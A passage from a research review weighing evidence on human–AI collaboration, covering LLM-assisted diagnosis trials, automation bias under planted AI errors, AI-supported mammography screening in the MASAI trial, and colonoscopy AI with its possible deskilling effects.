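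Similarly, in medicine, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. AI help improved the quality of clinical documents, but their factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%, depending on the study.

### Whether participants could learn when to trust the tool

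A participant who never finds out which answers were right has little basis for deciding when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked how many of the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis gave people a chance to learn (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*). The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on outcomes.

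Ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer, nearly always after every case. The tasks included predicting whether offenders would be rearrested, screening X-rayed baggage, judging the tone of beer reviews and predicting basketball results. Berger and colleagues estimated synergy separately for experiments with and without this feedback.

| Condition | Estimated g for synergy | 95% credible interval |
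|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The only clear result is a loss in accuracy when people saw explanations but got no feedback. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and without feedback a participant may never discover that the answer was wrong.

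None of the experiments randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference. Only three of them tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. Berger and colleagues also looked at three datasets of individual cases and found that people moved towards a better-performing AI over time when they had useful information about its reliability.

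Feedback is also less useful when the tool rarely errs. In 30 cases, an AI with 73% accuracy makes about eight errors, which may be enough to reveal a pattern. If the AI is 98% accurate, more than half of its users will see no errors in 30 cases. The problem is worse for rare disasters, which give reviewers almost no outcomes to learn from. Some decisions also prevent the outcome that would show whether they were needed. A bridge inspector who closes a lane and has the bearing replaced may never learn whether the old bearing would have failed.

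### Doctors with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a widely cited trial from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had up to an hour to work through six cases adapted from real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the reference sources. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

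The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The score covered reasoning and next steps as well as the diagnosis, so this does not mean that GPT-4 named the right disease 92% of the time.

Poor prompting might explain the gap, because the researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* gives some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. It sorted chat logs from two randomised trials by how much of the case the physician entered. Some physicians pasted in the whole case and others typed short queries, as they would into a search engine, but no approach was associated with higher scores.

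Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused the six cases but changed how 70 physicians worked with the AI. They customised GPT-4 to make its own assessment, compare it with the physician's, and point out where the two disagreed. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional sources. Neither group of assisted physicians scored significantly differently from the AI alone, whose score the preprint gives as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results.

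The 75% figure came from the initial answers of the physicians who went first. Their later improvement could therefore be partly due to taking a second look at the case, which might have helped even without an AI. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that when the AI went second, its assessment, which was meant to be independent, drew on the physician's answer despite instructions to ignore it.

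A newer model improved doctors' accuracy more, but doctors using it still did worse than the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, mostly in France, diagnosed complex kidney cases. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, the doctor corrected the answer only 48% of the time.

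Before seeing the AI's suggestions, the doctors in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. They may have put less effort into an answer they expected to revise, as the incentive models predict, or the groups may have differed by chance. Either way, comparing the AI group's answers before and after the suggestions would exaggerate the benefit.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
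|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% | 47–83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The last column shows how far AI help moved doctors from their unaided score towards the AI's score. The percentages are not comparable across all three rows, because the kidney trial counted correct diagnoses while the other two also scored reasoning. Even so, the first trial's finding that access to a chatbot made almost no difference now looks unusual. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, still describes the first trial as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, overlooking the kidney trial.

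Other trials found benefits. At LUMS, a university in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested AI help for physicians who had taken a course on using it. Bentegeac and colleagues report that physicians with AI scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. In *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial of 249 people across Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, access to GPT-4o improved physicians' performance. GPT-4 also raised scores in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, where 92 physicians decided how to manage a patient's care instead of diagnosing an illness.

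The form of the advice seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which a standard AI answer raised accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5. Either gain could be due to chance, but the researchers found large differences between formats.

All of these trials used written cases or prepared images, so someone had already gathered the relevant facts. Goh and colleagues also left out extremely rare diseases, and Everett and colleagues used the same cases. The results are therefore better evidence about difficult but recognisable illnesses than about rare ones a doctor may see once in a career.

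### Forecasts and stated probabilities

Some of the pooled experiments asked people to predict outcomes. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) lists demand forecasting among the tasks on which people with AI often did worse than the AI alone. But counting correct answers gives the same score to a forecaster who was 51% sure and one who was 99% sure. The Brier score accounts for how sure each forecaster was, and it also shows when combining a person's forecasts with an AI's is worthwhile.

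Suppose an organisation simply averages the two probabilities. For any set of questions,

Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − D/4

where D is the mean squared difference between the person's forecasts and the AI's. Lower scores are better, so the average always does at least as well as the midpoint of the two scores, and disagreement improves it further. To beat the better forecaster, D must be more than twice the gap between their scores.

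For example, suppose the person scores 0.20 and the AI scores 0.16. If their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, D is 0.04 and the average scores 0.17, which is worse than the AI alone. If they differ by 30 points, D is 0.09 and the average scores 0.1575, slightly better than the AI. If the AI improves to 0.12 while the person stays at 0.20, a simple average helps only if their forecasts differ by more than 40 points. Giving the AI more weight reduces the difference needed, but the organisation needs a record of past forecasts to choose the weights.

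For rare events, such a record takes a long time to build. Suppose bearings fail 3% of the time, and a tester wants to show that a constant forecast of 3% beats one of 1%. To have an 80% chance of showing this at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need about 2,300 independent cases, including about 70 failures.

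## Experiments in which the AI's advice is wrong

When failures are rare, waiting for them takes too long, so some experimenters make the AI fail on purpose. Planted errors also show whether people check the AI's answers or just copy them, a difference that appears only when the AI is wrong. Ordinary accuracy scores can't show this. If an AI is right in 90% of cases, someone who copies all its answers scores 90%, which may be as high as the score of someone who checks each one.

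Experimenters need a comparison group without the AI. Suppose 40% of unaided people answer a question correctly, but only 15% do so after seeing a wrong suggestion. The suggestion then lowered the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points. If hardly anyone can answer unaided, following the wrong suggestion shows only that people didn't know the answer.

Following a tool that is usually right can be sensible, so even a large drop in accuracy when its advice is wrong doesn't prove that people were foolish to defer to it. Experiments with planted errors measure how much deference harms decisions when the tool fails, but not how often it fails.

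### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Seeing an AI's answer may make people less willing to say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, so a language model tends to invent them. The model in these experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants never saw its name.

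In the first experiment, people who could consult the AI declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people who couldn't. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers and found a larger difference. In three further experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

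| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Recorded answers, on request | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Payment rule explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Payment rule repeated at every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
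| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the wrong advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right on their own, as well as some cases of "I don't know". In the one experiment that asked about confidence, people with AI averaged 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

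Money made people ask for the AI's advice less often, and their accuracy rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more questions, but that AI would weaken this effect. The data did not support the prediction. When the researchers repeated the payment rule at every question, money raised the share of declined questions by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it, and the gap between these increases could easily be chance. Proportionally, the effect was even larger with AI, where the share rose fourfold, from 2% to 8%. But people with AI still declined far less often than people without it.

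The payment rule made answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. When the rule was repeated at every question, people with AI answered 16% of questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, losing an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation, which also fits their confidence figures, is that people's threshold was fine but they overestimated their chance of being right. People with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, and anyone who did have a 73.5% chance of being right should answer. The difference matters because a penalty gives people a reason to decline when they know they are guessing, but little reason when they believe they know the answer. The researchers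 acknowledge that they can't yet separate trust in the AI from other mechanisms.

The researchers chose film trivia questions that a weak model would fail, so their results can't show how often AI misleads people in practice. In July 2026 they tried three stronger models, which all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct, though doing so would then harm them less. The participants also had no training in the subject and only cents to lose. A bridge inspector has more reason to admit doubt, but if a tool had the same effect on her, she might not order the test that would show whether a bearing is cracked.

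### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied whether the AI was right, so they could measure both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. They used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if three printers take three minutes to print three posters, how long do 100 printers take to print 100 posters? Many people think of 100 minutes, but the answer is three minutes.

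Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on these puzzles in 9,593 trials. Most could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without access to the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. These last two figures include the many puzzles on which people chose not to consult it.

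Access to the assistant raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it weren't detectably less confident.

People who consulted the assistant followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Their needless-override rate was therefore about 7% and their catch rate at most 20%, since someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. By the break-even condition, reviewers with those rates improve on an AI only if it errs in more than about 27% of cases. In the earlier disaster-alarm example, a reviewer who could only add alarms was worthwhile when a disaster cost more than 980 times as much as a precaution. At the rates for these puzzles, a disaster would have to cost more than about 3,500 times as much. Professionals who know their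 subject may well do better, but it isn't safe to assume the 50% catch rate used in that example.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined task but keeps reasoning about the problem, as with a calculator. They note that surrender need not be irrational when the system is statistically better.

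In their own results, with right and wrong advice weighted equally, people with the assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than people without it. Given the measured gain from right advice and loss from wrong advice, the assistant could have been wrong on up to 64% of puzzles before average accuracy fell below the unaided level. This is partly because many people would have given the same wrong answers without the assistant.

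The experiment is better evidence that people deferred to the assistant than that they answered without thinking. Someone who reads the assistant's explanation, thinks about it and finds it convincing will give the same answer as someone who copies the answer without reading the explanation. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

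### Nurses, and what an average hides

Wrong advice does more damage in cases people can handle well by themselves. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine*, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. The researchers describe the study in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Participants worked without AI, with an AI-predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI annotations on the patient's data, or with both. Performing well meant reporting high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

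Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergency patients from other patients without AI. Suppose a nurse working without AI rates her concern for emergency patients three points higher than her concern for other patients. A 60% improvement widens that gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline leaves her equally concerned about both groups, and a 120% decline makes her more concerned about the patients who are in no danger.

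An average can hide the harm done by wrong advice. Suppose a hospital's tool gives good predictions for 90% of patients, which improve nurses' judgement by 60%, and misleading predictions for the other 10%, which worsen it by 108%. The average change is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, an improvement of about 43%. A hospital that saw only this average would probably buy the tool, although for one patient in ten its nurses could no longer tell who was in danger. The effects of a real tool would vary less, because the published percentages describe the best and worst predictions. The pooled experiments on average accuracy have the same problem, since they mix cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong.

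Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* reports that neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better in every case. The algorithm struggled with some cases that unaided nurses found easy, so the two could have made up for each other's weaknesses. But when those cases came with misleading predictions, the nurses got them wrong too. Different strengths help only if the person can tell whose judgement to trust in each case, and the researchers found that the nurses couldn't do this reliably. They also concluded that the nurses had not simply made less effort. If that is right, the AI changed what the nurses saw in the data, and paying them to try harder might not help much.

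In joint activity testing, a tester selects cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly, has people work on them with and without the AI, and reports the results for each group separately. The method suits rare, high-loss decisions because the tester doesn't have to wait for failures. About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points.

A tester can plant only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of. A person who meets several errors in an afternoon may also be more alert than one who has seen none for years, so the measured catch rate could be too high. AI Frontiers acknowledges that the tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone. The researchers are developing software for such tests, so they have some interest in seeing them adopted.

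### Experienced readers and missing warnings

Almost all the participants in the nursing study were students, so it provides little evidence about experienced staff. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. No patient's care depended on the ratings, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a tool in clinical use would be.

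A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Ten readers are too few to establish the size of the effect, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors. Still, when a tool screens for rare disasters, this failure matters most, because the person is there to find what the tool missed.

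Sánchez reports that the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. The problem may therefore have less to do with machines than the term "automation bias" suggests. But a widely used AI can give the same wrong advice to thousands of physicians at once.

### Doctors who had learned about AI errors

Training seems an obvious remedy, since participants in the film and puzzle experiments had no particular reason to expect mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.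 For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set, which had errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the group with the flawed set must have been right about 62% of the time on the other three. These physicians therefore reached the right diagnosis in more than half of the cases with bad advice, either by rejecting it or by not consulting it.

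The trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable, but it can't show that the training failed. As Sánchez points out, it had no group of untrained physicians, who might have done worse. It also had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of the help correct advice would have given.

The LUMS trial, in which physicians scored much higher with AI than without it, also enrolled only people who had taken a course. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that AI helps more when paired with such training. To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, then give both groups some wrong advice.

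### Showing how reliable the advice is

If people can't tell good advice from bad, the tool could display how likely it is to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, but the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

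That would be about half of the 14-point loss in the trial of AI-trained physicians, if the errors did equal damage in both trials. The comparison is rough because the trials used different models and the interval is wide. The researchers also introduced the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so the result doesn't show which one helped.

The ratings were averages of ratings by three language models from different families, not ChatGPT's own stated uncertainty. This probably works well for errors the researchers planted in the recommendations, since other models have no particular tendency to share them. It may work less well for a model's natural mistakes, because models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. In those cases the light could be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

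Showing a probability instead of a bare verdict does not protect people if the probability is wrong. The nurses saw percentages, and misleading percentages still misled them. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people spent much less time on statements when the AI showed high confidence. This saves effort if the AI's confidence is accurate, but it also means that people give the least attention to confident errors.

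### Incentives, explanations and answering first

Paying people for accuracy reduces the errors caused by wrong AI advice, but most of those errors remain. In the film experiments, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 17 to 20 points when nothing was at stake. Payment reduced that loss by about a third in two experiments and by about a tenth in the other. Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback after each puzzle, and faulty advice still lowered accuracy. All of these experiments were short, so they can't show how people respond when their careers are at risk. Larger penalties might make people check the advice more carefully, or follow it so that nobody can blame them for overruling the tool.

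Explanations have been less effective. In the nursing study, adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone both improved and worsened judgement, as the predictions did, but to a smaller degree. Shaw and Nave's assistant explained its wrong answers, and most people who consulted it still followed those answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

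A model's explanation usually supports the answer it has given, whether or not that answer is right. Sánchez therefore distinguishes explanations added afterwards from models whose workings people can inspect directly. An explanation is more useful when it points to something the reader can check quickly, such as a spot on a scan, than when checking it takes as much reasoning as solving the case.

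Answering before seeing the advice should protect people's own judgement, because they have to look at the evidence before the AI can influence them. Sánchez includes this habit in a description of well-calibrated reliance, but doesn't present it as a tested remedy. The trials that come closest to testing it are not encouraging. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's assessment first. In the kidney trial, doctors answered first, and when they were wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was correct, they adopted it only about half the time.

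Neither trial included planted errors, so neither shows whether answering first helps people reject bad advice. Answering first could plausibly make people more likely to keep their first answers, right or wrong, which would raise both the catch rate and the needless-override rate. Suppose it adds ten points to the catch rate and one point to the needless-override rate. If a missed error and a needless override are equally harmful, answering first is worthwhile only when the tool is wrong in more than about 9% of cases. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm, that threshold falls to about 0.1%.

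## Field trials at work, and skill after the tool is withdrawn

An experiment with planted errors usually takes no more than an afternoon. In a field trial, professionals use the tool on real cases for months, and it makes errors only at its natural rate. Breast screening provides the strongest evidence that sharing a decision with AI can work under these conditions.

### How a Swedish trial divided the reading

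European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. This double reading finds more cancers than a single reader, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI tool could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national programme to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the cancers diagnosed later.

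| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives (women recalled who had no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers surfacing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

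The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a woman is cleared at one screening and before her next. The researchers decided in advance that AI support would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The rate with AI support was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed, but the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

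Those rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer surfaced afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers, which leaves about 65 to explain. Some may be slow-growing cancers that double reading would have found at the next screening, others might never have caused harm, and part of the difference may be chance. AI support did not find more of the low-grade early cancers that are most likely to be harmless, but it did find 33 more invasive cancers of the lowest grade. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

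The tool gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the tool could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the images without the marks. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, shows where the cancers were.

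| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The second reader read only 7% of examinations, but these contained 85% of the cancers found. Having a second reader also read the examinations that scored 1 to 7 would have taken another 30,000 readings. Even if that reader had found as many additional cancers in them as the first reader did, the total would have risen by six.

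The score also changes how a radiologist should interpret what they see. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as likely in a breast with cancer as in one without, and the score does not already reflect it. In an examination that scored 10, the shadow raises the chance of cancer from 7% to 44%. In one that scored 1 to 7, it raises the chance from 0.02% to 0.2%. Lång and colleagues designed the trial to use this effect, expecting radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when the score was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high.

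The same effect can do harm when the score is wrong. In retrospective studies with the same version of the tool, only 45% of interval cancers had received a score of 10. More than half would therefore have gone to a single reader, who would often have seen a low score before looking at the images.

The researchers told the radiologists to recall women in the tool's highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women flagged in the first analysis, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. Recalling everyone flagged would have added 301 recalls to a total of 861. The screening results can't show how many of those 301 women had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed.

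It is hard to say how much of MASAI's benefit came from the division of work and how much from the tool's accuracy. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes two other prospective trials with smaller gains. In one, a radiologist with AI as the second reader found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other, a Korean trial, a single reader found 14% more with AI support. The review advises against pooling these results with MASAI's because the trials addressed different questions. The trials also differed in software and population, and none compared MASAI's division of the reading with another use of the same tool.

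Routine screening programmes have also reported higher cancer detection with AI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings in Denmark with AI-assisted reading, and a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither was a randomised trial, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

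MASAI's 16 radiologists all worked at one site, and most had more than five years' experience. Before each session they rolled a die to decide whether to read with or without AI, so they all kept practising without it. Radiologists who used AI in every session would lose that practice. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists might come to rely too much on the tool if studies show it to be safe.

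### Colonoscopy: large gains in some trials, none in others

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel, looking for growths called polyps. The AI tool marks suspected polyps on the live image, but the endoscopist still does every examination. Adenomas are a type of polyp that can become cancer, and researchers usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one.

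| Study | Patients or procedures | Detection without AI | Detection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, randomised | 685 | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| Denmark, alternating fortnights | 795 | 46.6% | 59.1% |
| Sweden, randomised | 240 | 41% | 43% |
| Observational study | 17,604 | 27.3% | 29.5% |

The Italian figures come from a trial by Repici and colleagues that Sánchez reviews. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025) describe the Danish trial in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*. Four centres switched the tool on and off every two weeks. Patients under surveillance after earlier polyps, who tend to have more polyps, made up 22% of the AI group and 14% of the group examined without AI. At the detection rates in a later Norwegian study, that imbalance would explain about 2 points of the 12.5-point gain, but not the 16-point gain among patients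 who came for screening.

*Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* (Schöler, Alavanja and colleagues, 2024), the Swedish trial, found no significant increase in adenoma detection with AI. Because the trial had only 240 patients, its results are compatible with anything from a relative fall of 21% to a rise of 44%. Endoscopists with AI found serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer, in 22% of patients, compared with 11% without AI. They also used a special colour-imaging technique much more often when they had AI, which may account for some of that difference.

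Many of the additional polyps found with AI are small. In the Danish trial, 145 of the 160 additional polyps sent for laboratory examination were 5 mm or smaller. The large observational study, *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, found no increase in the detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, reports that it is still unknown whether finding more tiny polyps prevents deaths. It also reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which can mean unnecessary procedures.

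The studies disagree about who benefits. In Denmark, experts' detection rate rose from 47.3% to 59.9%. The rate for less experienced endoscopists rose nearly as much, from 43.9% to 55.2%, but they performed only 149 examinations, so the result could be due to chance. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found that inexperienced endoscopists detected polyps of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of procedures with AI, up from 31.9%, while experienced ones showed no gain. Part of the disagreement may come from the Norwegian study's exclusion of the smallest polyps, which account for most of the gain in Denmark.

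### Two studies of skill without the tool

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how endoscopists who regularly use AI perform without it. They studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres then randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without AI, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% before the tool was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

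Pedersen and colleagues followed endoscopists in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They found no significant loss of skill.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all with over 2,000 procedures | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided procedures before AI | 795 | 1,753 |
| Later unaided procedures | 648, while AI was in use for others | 1,521, after AI was removed |
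| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, sized by eye |
| Detection before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; inexperienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76–1.12); inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The odds ratio is the odds of a detection after AI was introduced divided by the odds before, so a ratio below 1 indicates a loss. For experienced endoscopists, the Norwegian interval excludes a loss as large as the main Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. "No significant loss" is therefore compatible with a fall in their detection rate from 28% to about 23%, the lower end of the interval.

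Both studies could also be right, because they measured skill at different times. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients and may have looked less carefully when it was off. The Hospitalist quotes Budzyń and Romańczyk as seeing "a genuine change in behavior", which need not mean a lasting loss of ability. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after AI is removed. Their figures average over the whole period after removal, so they could hide a brief drop in the first week or two. Such a drop would still matter to a hospital whose tool suddenly failed.

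Anything else that changed around the end of 2021 could have skewed the Polish comparison. After AI was introduced, procedures were randomly assigned to use it or not, but patients were not randomly divided between the periods before and after. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they might have missed other differences between the patients, or a change in workload. HMP Global Learning Network reports a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the 6-point fall. Treating all 1,443 procedures as independent gives almost exactly the same interval. But only 19 endoscopists did the procedures, and if each one's detection rate drifts for individual reasons, the evidence is weaker than that interval implies.

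The Norwegian study had no comparison group that never used AI. The inexperienced endoscopists' procedures after AI was removed took place, on average, about 17 months later than their procedures before it was introduced, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Their patients had also changed, with fewer cases of inflammatory bowel disease, a condition in which endoscopists found fewer polyps. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures after AI was removed. If AI did not help the experienced endoscopists while they had it, they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

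Pedersen and colleagues count six endoscopists who got worse, five who improved and two who stayed the same. These individual results are weak evidence, because for someone with a true detection rate of 28% who performs 100 procedures before AI and 100 after, chance alone can easily move the result by 12 points in either direction. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, though it too may have mixed the tool's effect with ordinary learning.

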